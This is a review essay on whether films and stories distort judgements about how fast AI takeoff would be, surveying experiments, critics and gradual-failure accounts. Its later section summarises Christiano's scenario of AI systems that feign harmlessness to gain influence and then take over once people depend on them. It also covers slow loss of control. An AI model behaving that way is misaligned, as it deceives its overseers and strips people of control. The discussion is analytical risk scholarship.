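Detail misleads experts as well. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studied political forecasters for two decades, tested the scenario exercises that companies and governments use to stop planners fixing on a single future. His 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* reports that experts who worked through several detailed futures tended to raise the probability of many of them at once, until the total exceeded 100 percent. Those who drew on many different ideas, and who normally forecast better, were more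 prone to this than those who relied on one big theory. The experts were judging questions such as whether Canada would break up, so the result should apply fairly directly to people who write or read AI scenarios. Someone who has just read a vivid account of a takeoff lasting days can check for this error by writing down probabilities for days, months, years and decades together and seeing whether they add up to 100 percent.

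Yudkowsky thought the worst effect of borrowed stories was that they stop people from using their own imaginations. *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025) offers some evidence against this. It describes an experiment in which participants suggested harms that medical AI might cause, which the researchers sorted into 17 types. Among people who saw no story, three types made up 79 percent of the answers. People who read a story gave more varied answers, and those who could also discuss the story interactively gave the most varied. The entropy of the answers was 2.3 without a story, 2.9 with one, and 3.7 with discussion, as if they had been spread evenly over about 5, 8 and 13 types. Stories written to show unfamiliar harms can evidently widen the range of harms people think of, though a film that everybody has already seen may still narrow it.

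### Good-story bias and two opposite corrections

The details in a story can make it seem likelier than it is, but stories are also a biased selection of possible futures. This selection is the source of what Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, called good-story bias. If films, television and novels shape which futures feel realistic, people should suspect that they overrate the futures that make good stories, because those feel familiar. The premise is plausible, since much of what people hear about the future is fiction. Bostrom proposed giving more belief to boring hypotheses and less to dramatic ones.

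In Bostrom's boring scenario, humankind suddenly goes extinct, without warning, and no other civilization takes its place. He wrote that this might be much more probable than human heroes driving off an invasion of monsters or robot warriors, but it "wouldn't be much fun to watch". Few films show it, so viewers may wrongly conclude that it is too far-fetched to take seriously. Correcting for this bias would shift probability towards disasters that are hard to sell as stories. He thought it might also raise the total probability of disaster, which makes sense if films usually end with a rescue.

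His correction therefore makes abrupt endings seem likelier. Elsewhere in the paper he calls relatively sudden extinctions "bangs" and gradual, irrevocable losses of what people value "whimpers". The boring scenario, a disaster that kills everyone quickly and without warning, is a bang, and LessWrong's *Good-Story Bias* gives the same example. Bostrom also lists a badly programmed superintelligence among the bangs.

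He did not claim to have measured the bias. He called the psychology of risk perception a "rather messy field", said the evidence on how people estimate risks was ambiguous, and warned against applying findings about personal risks to human extinction. The correction also applies only to intuitions that came from stories, not to a belief in fast takeoff that rests on other grounds.

Agar and Vilaça use much the same idea to raise concern about a slow threat, climate change. They borrow the word "charisma" from the sociologist Max Weber, who used it for a quality that makes people treat someone as having superhuman powers, and apply it to causes of extinction. They say climate change lacks the charisma of Skynet, and compare this with conservation, where people care far more about the Siberian tiger than about the sandy blind mole-rat. The psychologist Elke Weber has argued that people have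 a "finite pool of worry", so that more worry about one danger leaves less for others. Agar and Vilaça conclude that people risk worrying too much about Skynet and too little about climate change.

They distinguish between changes in worry caused by new evidence and changes with other causes. A new climate report with worse findings is a good reason to worry more, while a film with attractive actors is not. They think ChatGPT gave people some real reason to worry more about superintelligence, but that part of the increase came from stories. They present this as a conjecture. They did not survey anyone, and they do not estimate how likely a hostile superintelligence is, which they would need to do to say that people worry too much.

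The two corrections depend on different features of a scenario, and speed is not really one of them in either case.

| Scenario | Why it makes a good or dull story | How the correction changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden extinction with no successor | No warning and nobody to fight | Bostrom: likelier than it feels |
| Heroes drive off robot warriors | A battle and a rescue | Bostrom: less likely than it feels |
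| A hostile superintelligence like Skynet | A famous enemy with superhuman powers | Agar and Vilaça: deserves less worry than it gets |
| Climate change | No enemy, and harm that falls mostly on the poor | Agar and Vilaça: deserves more worry than it gets |
| An AI that wins silently in a day | No battle, but a familiar enemy | Pulled both ways |
| People slowly lose control to AI | No battle and no single enemy | Upwards on Agar and Vilaça's reasoning; Bostrom's example does not cover it |

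Bostrom's scenario is boring because people get no warning and nobody resists. An AI that hid its abilities and won in a day would fit that description, but Bostrom's scenario also has no successor, whereas the AI would still be there. Agar and Vilaça treat Skynet as charismatic because it is powerful, beyond human understanding and famous. If they are right, people should worry somewhat less about a hostile AI, whether its takeoff lasted a day or ten years. They discuss speed mainly when they mention *The Day After Tomorrow*, a 2004 film that raised concern about climate change by turning it into an abrupt ice age.

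Defenders of gradual AI disaster could use either argument. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) discusses several such accounts, including Atoosa Kasirzadeh's, in which lesser harms from AI accumulate, and one by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, who contrast gradual disempowerment with a sudden loss of control. Neither scenario would make a good film, but that alone cannot show that people underrate its likelihood. The same is true of Bostrom's sudden extinction. Since the argument favours both the fastest and the slowest scenarios, it cannot show which is likelier.

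Other people share Agar and Vilaça's suspicion. According to *Why They Disagree* (2025), two speakers in the debate over AI risk argued that fiction and culture condition people to fear extinction by AI. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, an interview study, one expert said that the "wonderful stories" in Bostrom's book make the subject easy to discuss, but that this does not make it the greatest risk. These are opinions, and nobody in either source measured the influence of stories.

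The idea of a finite pool of worry has been easier to test. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms such as bias, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. In two of the experiments, the headlines about the threat to humanity raised ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Concern about present harms did not consistently fall, and in the first experiment the rating of AI's capability to cause them rose a little.

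This counts against the idea that worry about AI catastrophe crowds out other worries, at least within one person and over a few minutes. The experiments compared one AI risk with another, so they do not directly test for a trade-off between worry about AI and worry about climate change. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that newspapers and governments could still neglect one subject while attending to another.

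### Absorption and recent experiments with AI

Unlike a headline, a good story may persuade partly by absorbing the reader. In 2000 Melanie Green and Timothy Brock gave people a story in which a psychiatric patient stabs a young girl to death at a shopping mall. Readers who were more absorbed in the story held beliefs closer to it, for instance about how likely such attacks are, and labelling it as fact or fiction made little difference. This is good evidence that fiction can affect probability judgements, but much of it is correlational, and people who already found the events believable may have become absorbed more easily. The story also concerned how often something happens, while takeoff speed is about how long a single event would take.

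Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The As-If Machine*, tested a more personal kind of story. In their system, people write a story about how a future event affects their own lives, while a language model suggests how to continue. In the first experiment, with 1,007 people, those who used the system on its intended topic wrote about waiting 14 months for a medical specialist after cuts to research training. In the second, with 894 people, the topic was a cyberattack on satellites. Others read an expert's story on the same issue or used the system to write about something unrelated.

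Writing a personal story made the risk feel closer than reading the expert's story did, by 0.36 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.38 in the second. The effect on policy opinions was 0.16 in the first and 0.54 in the second. Both effects tended to be larger among people who knew little about the subject. The researchers found that the personal stories influenced opinions mainly by making the issue feel relevant to people's own lives, and much less through absorption.

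Neither experiment measured how probable people thought the events were, and neither concerned AI catastrophe, so the results bear on takeoff only indirectly. If relevance to one's own life matters more than excitement, a film about a military computer may persuade less than its fame suggests, and a story about losing one's job to AI over several years might persuade more, which would make the gradual view more convincing.

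In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) tested how reading a vivid AI scenario affected specialists' views. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly published researchers, and 111 responded. Each rated nine statements about AI before and after reading one of four randomly assigned texts. One was from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which Field chose as an emotionally resonant scenario set in the near future. Another was a *WIRED* article that did not mention human-level AI or existential risk. People were slightly more concerned after reading, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance, and the vivid scenario had about the same effect as the *WIRED* article.

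Field takes this as a sign that worldviews are settled. He may be right, but only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per text if the groups were equal, so the study could have detected only a large change. None of the nine statements was about takeoff speed.

Prior knowledge also mattered in a second survey. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed 89 people before and after a talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares wrote with Yudkowsky. Among people who knew little about the subject, 60 percent raised their estimate of the risk from unimpeded AI development and none lowered it, while 20 percent of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it. After the talk, the median estimate for the whole audience was 70 percent.

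The argument came from an advocate, the audience had chosen to come, there was no comparison group, and there were probably few experts. Still, the difference between newcomers and experts fits what Ashkinaze and colleagues found. If stories do shift beliefs about takeoff, they probably affect the general public more than the researchers who argue about it.

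## Whether looking like a film plot makes fast takeoff seem absurd

Films have made a machine takeover easy to picture and also easy to ridicule. When someone describes an AI that becomes superintelligent within days, someone else may reply that they have seen that film. People use this objection in two ways. Some mean only that the forecast resembles fiction and is therefore probably false, which is a dismissal that would work equally well against any forecast that had already appeared in a film. Others name a feature that the films and the forecast share, such as a single moment that decides everything, and argue that real events don't go that way. This second objection is about the forecast's structure, and it could be right even if nobody had ever made a film about AI.

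### The expert panel of 2009

In 2008 the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence set up a panel of leading researchers to consider the field's long-term effects. Its two chairs published some of the findings in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009). One group of panellists looked at fears that science fiction had popularised for decades. The group thought that the public, science-fiction writers and futurists dwelt on radical outcomes and overlooked more ordinary problems and opportunities, and it wanted AI researchers to tell outsiders how unlikely the radical outcomes were. The panel as a whole was sceptical of the "radical views expressed by futurists and science-fiction authors" and of an intelligence explosion.

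Horvitz and Selman came close to simply dismissing an intelligence explosion. They gave almost no argument against it beyond remarking that researchers themselves found the pace of progress somewhat disappointing. Putting futurists and novelists in the same sentence makes the forecast look foolish without answering it. But some panellists also recommended more research to define an intelligence explosion properly and work out how likely it was, so they can't have thought the idea merely ridiculous.

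In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about five years after the 2009 panel, Selman recalled that the panel had seen no great urgency. The warnings came from outside AI, and panellists felt they were too alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped". By the time of the slides, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machine perception was finally starting to work. The warnings resembled *The Terminator* as much as they had in 2009. If researchers had been discounting them for that resemblance, better evidence of progress was enough to overcome it.

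At least one later paper omits the panel's remark about fiction. Thorstad (2024) begins *Against the singularity hypothesis* by quoting the panel's complaint about a tendency to dwell on radical outcomes, but leaves out the words that identify whose tendency it was. He also writes that the idea of an intelligence explosion "drew the panel's ire", which is stronger than anything in the chairs' account.

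Thorstad, a philosopher, bases his objections to fast takeoff on how growth works, not on its resemblance to fiction. In one of Bostrom's models, a machine's intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad replies that very fast growth tends to level off. A famous model from 1960 predicted that the world's population would become infinite by 2026, but forecasters now expect it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Research also tends to get harder as people use up the easy ideas. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars spent on research, but by the 2000s they approved fewer than one.

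He also argues that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. By "extraordinary" he means that a claim has a low probability before anyone looks at the specific evidence for it. He calls fast takeoff extraordinary because of the growth it would need, not because it resembles science fiction.

### Brooks, Eden and the founders of Mechanize

Brooks (2017), a roboticist who once ran a large computing laboratory at MIT, put "Hollywood scenarios" sixth on a list of seven mistakes people make about the future of AI. He complains that films usually change one thing and leave the rest of the world as it is. In *Bicentennial Man*, a walking, talking robot serves breakfast to a man reading a printed newspaper. In *Blade Runner*, a detective uses a coin-operated pay phone to call a robot that is almost indistinguishable from a person. Brooks thinks people who fear a sudden superintelligence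 make the same mistake by imagining today's world with one astonishing machine added.

In his view, merely annoying machines would come first, then "the really grumpy machines", then more intelligent and belligerent ones, all before any machine that wanted to destroy people. People would change both the machines and their surroundings along the way, so a superintelligence would not suddenly surprise them.

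Christiano made much the same argument without the films, and it has the same weakness. Grumpy machines give people useful experience only if they are around for long enough. In a takeoff lasting days, the world might go from annoying machines to dangerous ones before anyone had time to learn from the annoying ones. Brooks assumes that each stage would last long enough, which is what the two sides disagree about.

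He gives separate reasons for expecting slow change. When he wrote, the American nuclear missile force still used eight-inch floppy disks, and he had seen factory computers running software from 1990. These examples show how slowly new technology replaces old, but not how slowly an AI would become more capable. He also noted that no program could understand a page of code as well as a student after a month of lessons. That was a good reason in 2017 to think self-improving AI was remote, but it no longer holds.

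Eden (2016) had already complained about the comparison with films in *The Singularity Controversy*. He had helped edit a volume of essays for and against the singularity, and he wrote that critics often attacked film plots as if the essayists had defended them, though most of the essayists explicitly rejected the idea of a robot uprising. Some critics even attributed film plots to writers who had carefully distanced themselves from them. He conceded that films had shaped the popular meaning of "singularity", and that some philosophers and scientists had used films to explain the idea.

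Eden's main defence is that the danger comes from an AI that is indifferent to people, not one that hates them. This is a good answer to people who think AI researchers fear Skynet's malice, but it doesn't address the speed of takeoff. An indifferent AI that surpassed its makers in an afternoon would still resemble the computer in *Colossus*. Eden also made discontinuity part of his definition of a singularity, although he allowed that it might last anywhere from a few hours to several decades. A critic who finds a takeoff of a few hours absurd has therefore understood at least one version of the forecast correctly.

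*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), a more recent attack on stories, responds to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and doesn't mention films. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu founded Mechanize, a company whose critics say its work will destroy the world, so they have an obvious stake in the debate.

They object that the book uses fiction where it needs evidence. One of its three parts is a story about an imaginary AI, and nearly every chapter is fiction or opens with an allegory. The chapter with the main argument has about 800 words of dialogue between two aliens and more than 1,400 words about an invented company. They found effectively no empirical research in that chapter. Their objection would apply equally to a dull story, because it concerns the book's method.

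Barnett and colleagues also question the sharp line that Yudkowsky and Soares draw between the time before an AI could kill everyone and the time after. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers can test their ideas only before that line, and that the ideas then have to work on the first try. Barnett and colleagues reply that Microsoft would be hard to shut down but could not take over the world, and that AIs should pass through a similar middle stage in which people can find problems and fix them. Their evidence is that OpenAI's models became much easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5, as the company released them, found faults and corrected them.

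Yudkowsky and Soares anticipated the objection that AI might improve slowly. They argue by analogy that people who try to enslave young dragons will be killed once the dragons are grown, whether they grow quickly or slowly. Barnett and colleagues reply that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether slower growth would make them safer. Their complaint about fictional evidence is fair, but their own main example, generations of genetically enhanced humans whose makers learn from each stage, hasn't happened either. If the dragon argument is right, a gradual takeoff could be just as deadly as a fast one, and refuting fast takeoff would do little to refute Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

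### Lee's objection

The journalist Timothy B. Lee made the most careful case against film-like forecasts in *Predictions of AI doom are too much like Hollywood movie plots*, published in his newsletter Understanding AI in August 2024. He starts with *The Imitation Game*, a film about Alan Turing's work on German codes in the Second World War. In the film, Turing is in a bar when he realises that many German messages contain the same phrases. He races back to his machine and breaks the code in less than three minutes. Real codebreakers already knew about this kind of attack, and Turing and his colleagues spent months improving their methods. The film also gives him a team of about six, although thousands of people worked at Bletchley Park.

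Lee thinks it is silly to reject a forecast for being science fiction. Self-driving cars and talking computers were science fiction a generation ago, and he expects the future to feel even more like it. But he objects that forecasts of AI catastrophe, like films, leave out most of the people and most of the steps. A film only has to entertain, but a forecast is meant to predict what will happen, so he thinks it is a bad sign when one feels like a script.

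Lee thinks stories of fast takeoff get the turning point wrong, when an AI begins to improve itself and sets off an intelligence explosion. He says AI has already been helping to improve AI for some time, without much drama. In the paper describing its Llama 3.1 models, Meta mentioned using Llama-based models to filter or produce training data, and Lee counted more than 30 such uses. He thought AI might write 80, 90 or even 95 percent of the code for new models within a few years, and Anthropic now reports a share in that range for its own code. He saw no clear point at which machines would take over the job. Even if they did, he thought productivity might not jump, because they would already be doing most of the work.

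Meanwhile, the number of people working on the models grew, from around 170 credited in the Llama 2 paper to 736 in the Llama 3.1 paper. When Bostrom wrote in 2014, nobody could have known that building a leading model would involve collecting data, improving the design and constructing huge computing clusters, as it does now. Lee concluded that a takeoff of minutes, hours or days "makes no sense" any more.

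He also objects to the single protagonist. Bostrom expected that the first superintelligence might gain control of the whole world, but when OpenAI releases a model, each customer gets a separate copy. Only so many chips can work on one copy because they can't exchange data fast enough, just as 60 men can't take one second to dig a hole that takes one man a minute. A company that wants full value from a model will therefore run many copies, and someone threatened by one copy could ask another for help.

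### The last human bottleneck

In the comments on Understanding AI, one reader replied that self-improvement becomes the main force only once AI has taken over the last few tasks that still need people, and that people limit the pace of progress until then.

Suppose a research project takes people 100 days, and AI does its share of the work in almost no time. If AI does half of the work, the project takes 50 days. At 80 percent it takes 20 days, at 95 percent five, and at 99 percent one. Automating the first half of the work only doubles the speed of research, while going from 95 to 99 percent makes it five times as fast. At 100 percent, people no longer limit the speed. So the fact that AI would already be doing most of the work is a weak reason to think, as Lee does, that productivity need not jump.

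But the example doesn't lead to an overnight takeoff either. By the time AI did 95 percent of the work, research would already be going 20 times as fast, and people would surely notice. A jump from ordinary progress to superintelligence would require the last several human tasks to disappear at about the same time. AI's share of the work would also take time, since experiments and training runs need computers that are often busy. And some of the remaining human tasks might be hard to automate, such as the two Lee mentioned, building data centres and persuading specialists to supply data.

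Lee's years of reporting on self-driving cars gave him another reason for patience. He recalled that in 2016 people in the industry thought widespread use was about five years away, and they were wrong. He put this down mostly to the world being complicated, and said the last few faults nearly always take longer to fix than people expect. One reader thought strict limits on testing had played a massive role. Lee admitted that the specific reasons were still unclear to him.

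If AI research goes the same way, the last human tasks could take many years to automate. That would delay takeoff, but it wouldn't necessarily make takeoff slow once those tasks were automated. The two sides therefore disagree about whether AI will take over the last tasks one at a time, over years, or nearly all at once.

Other readers disputed the idea that many copies would protect people. Lee had written that a chess player with a powerful program of her own would have a much fairer fight against a chess program. Readers answered that teams of people and programs beat programs alone only for a while, and that in a 30-second game the person would slow the program down. Another reader thought that a human general could command a robot army without much disadvantage as long as he left the details to the robots.

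Whoever is right about that, it has little to do with speed, because a thousand copies could all become superintelligent in the same week. Only Lee's argument about the turning point counts against a fast takeoff, since his argument about the protagonist counts against one AI ruling the world afterwards.

He also applied his objection to the gradual view of Holden Karnofsky and Dan Hendrycks, who expect people to create billions of AI systems and slowly lose control as the systems grow richer and more powerful. He thinks this forecast gives AIs human traits such as greed and ambition, much as films do with HAL or C-3PO. So a gradual takeover can evidently look like a film too when its AIs have personalities.

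### What the resemblance is worth as evidence

Most of these critics would still have an argument if nobody had made the films.

| Year | Who | What they say about fiction | What remains without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Horvitz and Selman | Novels and films feed fears of losing control | Little, except that AI progress had been disappointing |
| 2017 | Brooks | Films change one thing and leave the world as it was | Weaker machines would come first, and people would adapt |
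| 2024 | Thorstad | Nothing | Fast growth levels off, and research gets harder |
| 2024 | Lee, in Understanding AI | Films need a turning point and a hero | AI already helps to build AI, and many copies would exist |
| 2025 | Barnett and colleagues | Stories replace evidence | AIs would pass through a middle stage in which people can correct them |

Dismissing fast takeoff because it resembles a film plot might still have some merit. People are drawn to scenarios that make good stories whether or not they are likely, so the popularity of such a scenario is weak evidence that it will happen. Someone who proposes a duller scenario may have a better reason for it, since the story itself is less appealing.

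Bayes' rule shows how much difference this could make. It updates the probability of a claim by comparing how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. As an invented example, suppose there are 1,000 dull scenarios and 1,000 story-like ones, and 5 percent of each, or 50, are true. People put forward 60 percent of the true dull scenarios and 10 percent of the false ones. They are much less careful with the story-like scenarios, and put forward 90 percent of the true ones and 60 percent of the false ones.

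| | Dull scenarios | Story-like scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| True and put forward | 30 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| False and put forward | 95 of 950 | 570 of 950 |
| Chance that one put forward is true | 30 of 125, or 24% | 45 of 615, or about 7% |

So a listener who knows only that someone has proposed a scenario should give a dull one about three times as much credence as one that resembles a film plot. This is the strongest argument for the film-plot objection, and it depends on the listener knowing nothing else.

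Even here, the story-like scenario's probability doesn't fall below its initial 5 percent. Because the scenario resembles a film, hearing about it raises that probability only a little, but hearing about it would lower the probability only if people put story-like scenarios forward more often when they are false than when they are true. Someone who goes from 5 percent to 1 percent merely because fast takeoff sounds like a film has made a mistake. So has someone who chose 5 percent because fast takeoff sounded fantastic and then lowers the estimate further because it resembles *The Terminator*, since this counts the same doubt twice.

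The difference between the two scenarios also disappears once the listener examines the argument for each. Suppose each argument is four times as likely to turn up if its scenario is true as if it is false. Starting from 5 percent, or odds of 1 to 19, each scenario now has odds of 4 to 19, which is about 17 percent. How eagerly people repeat the story no longer matters, because the listener was using that only as a clue to whether a good argument existed. The dull scenario falls from 24 percent to 17, because hearing somebody propose it had led the listener to expect a stronger argument than the one that turned up.

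Few people can fully check an argument about AI research, so how it reached them still matters a little. Writers may also have looked much harder for arguments that favour the exciting scenario. If so, a clever argument for it is less impressive than it seems. Readers can correct for this by asking how hard people have tried to argue for the alternatives.

Lee's point about turning points concerns what would have to happen, not why people talk about it, so it can push a listener's belief in a fast takeoff below where it started. Suppose that a takeoff lasting days would require a sudden turning point in AI research. A listener thinks such a turning point has a 50 percent chance of happening, and that a fast takeoff would follow it one time in ten, so the chance of a fast takeoff is 5 percent. If Lee persuades the listener that the chance of a turning point is only 20 percent, the chance of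 a fast takeoff falls to 2 percent, whether or not the listener has ever seen a film.

Films still have a modest use in Lee's argument because they can suggest where a forecaster might have simplified too much. Someone who notices that a forecast has one decisive moment and one main character can ask what happened to everyone else. His example is the Wright brothers, whose first powered flight in 1903 is famous, while few people know about the years of hard work before and after it. But real events can also have one decisive moment, so judging whether a forecast is too simple requires looking at the history of technology and the way AI research works.

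### What a sped-up disaster did to its audience

Few studies have tested whether an implausibly fast story makes people doubt the real danger behind it, but *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004) offered a good opportunity to do so. In the film, fresh water flowing into the North Atlantic shuts down an ocean current and causes a new ice age within days. Scientists were debating such a shutdown at the time, but on a far longer timescale. When researchers asked experts how likely abrupt climate change was, several refused to answer because the science was too uncertain.

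Lowe, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *Does tomorrow ever come?*, surveyed people at a cinema in Norwich, England, just before and just after they saw *The Day After Tomorrow*. Of the 404 people who started, 301 completed both parts. Average concern about climate change rose from 4.20 to 4.39 on a five-point scale. About 61 percent didn't change their answer, while about 26 percent became more concerned and 12 percent less. Concern about radioactive waste and the loss of species also rose, so the film seems to have made people more uneasy about the environment in general.

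But viewers also thought it slightly less likely that they would experience climate change in their own lifetimes. Their average rating fell from 5.55 to 5.32 on a scale from one to eight. They rated the sudden change shown in the film 4.34, near the middle of the scale.

A month later the researchers held discussions with 11 of the viewers, and most of them did not believe the events in the film at all. One said, "I don't believe any of the timescales", and asked how anyone could freeze the world in a day. Others thought gradual or minor change was more likely. Another viewer complained that the film never made clear where the truth ended and "Hollywood started", and thought it would have had more effect if that had been clear.

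The film seems to have raised viewers' concern about climate change while lowering their expectation of it. Both changes were small, there was no comparison group, and the concern may not have lasted, since one viewer said that such feelings fade as you get on with your life. The drop in expectation is also hard to interpret. "Climate change" may have meant something more extreme to people after the film than before it, and they may have been saying only that they didn't expect an ice age.

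If AI films work the same way, they could make people more worried about AI and less inclined to believe in an overnight takeoff. That would fit with people who say AI frightens them and still laugh at Skynet. But an absurd pace is harder to spot in an AI film, because everyone has some idea of how long a country takes to freeze and hardly anyone has a comparable sense of how fast a machine could improve itself. The people in Norwich were also reacting to a film, whereas the film-plot objection is a reaction to a forecast that reminds people of one. A closer test would give the same scientific forecast of abrupt change to people who had seen the film and people who hadn't.

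### Whether inconvenience explains the disbelief better

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, offered a different explanation in a 2025 review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He thinks the basic case for danger from AI is simple, and it is hard to put the chance of a catastrophe in the next decade below 5 or 10 percent. He was struck by how bad most of the replies are. People tell him that a past prediction failed, that nothing can destroy humanity because nothing has done so before, or that nobody may predict a disaster without an exact mathematical model. He doesn't mention the comparison with films, but it would fit in this list.

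Alexander's theory is that these replies stand in for a thought that people don't like to admit. They think the claim would inconveniently "change everything" if it were true, and it isn't obviously true, so it must be false. He says he often reasons like this himself. For example, he can't rule out claims that sperm counts are falling so fast that natural conception will soon be impossible, or that insects are dying out and will take the food chain with them, but he does very little about either.

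Hardly anyone doubts the decline of insects on the ground that it resembles a famous film, yet people can evidently shrug off that slow, undramatic catastrophe too. If so, some of the disbelief that people express by mentioning *The Terminator* would remain even if the film had never existed, and they would give another reason for it.

Both explanations can be true. In the same review, Alexander criticises the book's takeover story as "unnecessarily dramatic sci-fi" and says that each new twist gives readers another chance to find it crazy. He evidently thinks that drama makes people doubt a forecast more than they would if it were only inconvenient.

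Fast takeoff is both more like a film plot than slow takeoff and more inconvenient, because preparing for it means acting before seeing anything alarming. This makes it hard to tell from ordinary arguments about takeoff which of the two leads people to dismiss it.

An experiment could test whether people doubt a fast takeoff because it resembles a film plot or because believing in it would be inconvenient. Each person would read one of four forecasts, in which the takeoff is sudden or gradual and requires drastic action now or very little. If the resemblance to films causes the doubt, people should doubt the sudden takeoff more, however much action it requires. If inconvenience causes it, they should doubt the forecasts that require drastic action more, whether the takeoff is sudden or gradual. Alexander presents his theory as psychoanalysis, apologizes for doing so, and has no data of this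 kind.

He also defends the habit up to a point. Non-experts hear many warnings of disaster and can't investigate them all, and a society that acted on each one would have changed everything dozens of times for nothing. His example is the fear of overpopulation, which led to the forced sterilisation of millions of people and would have done far more harm if the whole world had taken it seriously. His counterexample is the first weeks of COVID, when the virus was still mostly in China and the media assured people that talk of a pandemic was speculative. He knows of no simple rule that people could have used to ignore the first warning and heed the second. He does think AI deserves more concern than falling sperm counts, because nobody could expect to correct the mistake after a superintelligence had arrived.

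## Whether gradual failure is overlooked as dull or trusted as sober

Nobody can dismiss a gradual loss of control by saying that it sounds like *The Terminator*, but people may overlook it because it has no villain and no battle. Or they may trust a forecast of it more than its arguments deserve, because a forecast without robots or a climax may sound like the work of a level-headed person.

Gradual failure is different from gradual takeoff, because AI could improve over ten years and then seize power in a day. Writers often describe both at once, which makes them easy to confuse.

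### Christiano's whimper and bang

Christiano begins *What failure looks like* (2019) with the "stereotyped image of AI catastrophe", in which a powerful, malicious AI surprises its makers and quickly gains a decisive advantage. He thought failure would probably look different, and described civilisation going out first "with a whimper" and then, in the second part, "with a bang". Bostrom had used the same words for slow and sudden disasters in 2002.

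Gradual failure, or the "whimper", comes from the gap between what people can measure and what they want. An AI can learn to persuade Bob to vote for Alice by trying many messages and seeing which ones work. Trial and error is little use for helping Bob work out whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants, because nobody can quickly check the answer. Likewise, an AI can learn to reduce reported crimes more easily than it can learn to prevent crime.

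Christiano expected machine learning to widen this gap. Companies would increasingly profit by manipulating customers and capturing regulators, and police forces would keep complaints down by hiding information. At first people would notice and choose better measures, but eventually the system would become too complicated for them to correct. There might never be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong, since people really would be getting richer for a while. A country that slowed down would fall behind. In the end, people would have no real influence over where society was going.

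The bang in Christiano's account comes from AI systems that seek influence. Training keeps the systems that score well, and these systems have a good reason to score well because people give more responsibility to AI that behaves. If people favour systems that seem harmless, seeming harmless becomes the best way to gain influence. Such systems would cooperate until people depended on AI too heavily to recover from a widespread failure. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack might cause a few automated systems to fail and disrupt others, and the systems that sought influence would have no more reason to behave. Christiano called this a "rapid phase transition" and expected it to cause a lot of obvious destruction. He also described a bloodless version, in which military leaders give an order and nobody follows it.

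*What failure looks like* (2019), the best-known description of gradual failure, ends suddenly in one of its two parts. Its timing is like that of Forster's "The Machine Stops", with years of growing dependence and then a quick collapse. In the comments, Christiano agreed that the second part "really is more like Terminator" and admitted that the first part was misleading about time. He expected AI capable of catastrophe to arrive only shortly before the singularity, so the slow decline could look brief to an onlooker. If there is a Dyson sphere (a structure that captures a star's energy) by 2050, he wrote, it isn't clear that anyone will care what happened in 2048 and 2049. He thought a robot takeover might follow the loss of control by something like a year.

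Christiano wanted to show what failure would look like if business went on much as usual, so that people could separate their doubts about fast takeoff from their doubts about any danger at all. Words like "stereotyped" suggest that he blamed storytelling for the usual picture, but he did not give this as a reason. If takeoff were fast enough, he expected events to look more like that picture, which he called "the caricature", with the same problems arising inside one laboratory instead of across the world.

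Wei Dai replied that the stereotyped image was still quite plausible, for instance if a lot of computing power had built up before somebody found the last missing piece. He also worried that a vivid story about one risk would stick in readers' minds until they thought it was the main danger, or the only one. He was talking about Christiano's story, so a gradual failure can evidently be memorable too. Carl Shulman, prompted by a Vox article about the post, objected that the mild wording hid the fact that AI would end up controlling every effective army. Christiano agreed that there had been a miscommunication about how his scenarios end.

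### Three accounts of slow collapse

Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Lauta and Matthijs Maas had presented a similar idea at a Cambridge conference in 2016. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, treat the risk of human extinction as a product of three things:

existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

Risk is the product of hazard, vulnerability and exposure. A hazard is an outside danger, such as an earthquake. Vulnerability is how easily a society's buildings and institutions would break, and exposure is how much of the society lies in the hazard's path, as when a city stands in an earthquake zone. Halving vulnerability therefore reduces risk as much as halving the hazard, and a fragile enough society could collapse after a small shock. The formula has limits, because no preparation would help against a physics experiment that made the region around Earth uninhabitable.

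They thought this applied to AI well before superintelligence. AI surveillance might stop someone from engineering a pandemic, but it could also help a totalitarian government, or upset the nuclear balance by revealing where countries hide their weapons. Unemployment, cyberattacks and propaganda might make people so distrustful that governments could no longer cooperate against other dangers.

Liu and colleagues call these disasters boring, say that historical collapses were boring too, and contrast their subject with more "spectacular" risks. But they mainly blame researchers for studying single events with a direct path to extinction, such as a nuclear war. They also think officials prefer simple technical fixes, which let officials look active and then stop. They refer to films only indirectly, citing "Terminator headlines" as an example of how the public stereotypes or dismisses disaster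 scenarios, which they think leads people to underrate extinction risks of every kind. This argument is closer to the film-plot objection than to the claim that dull scenarios are neglected.

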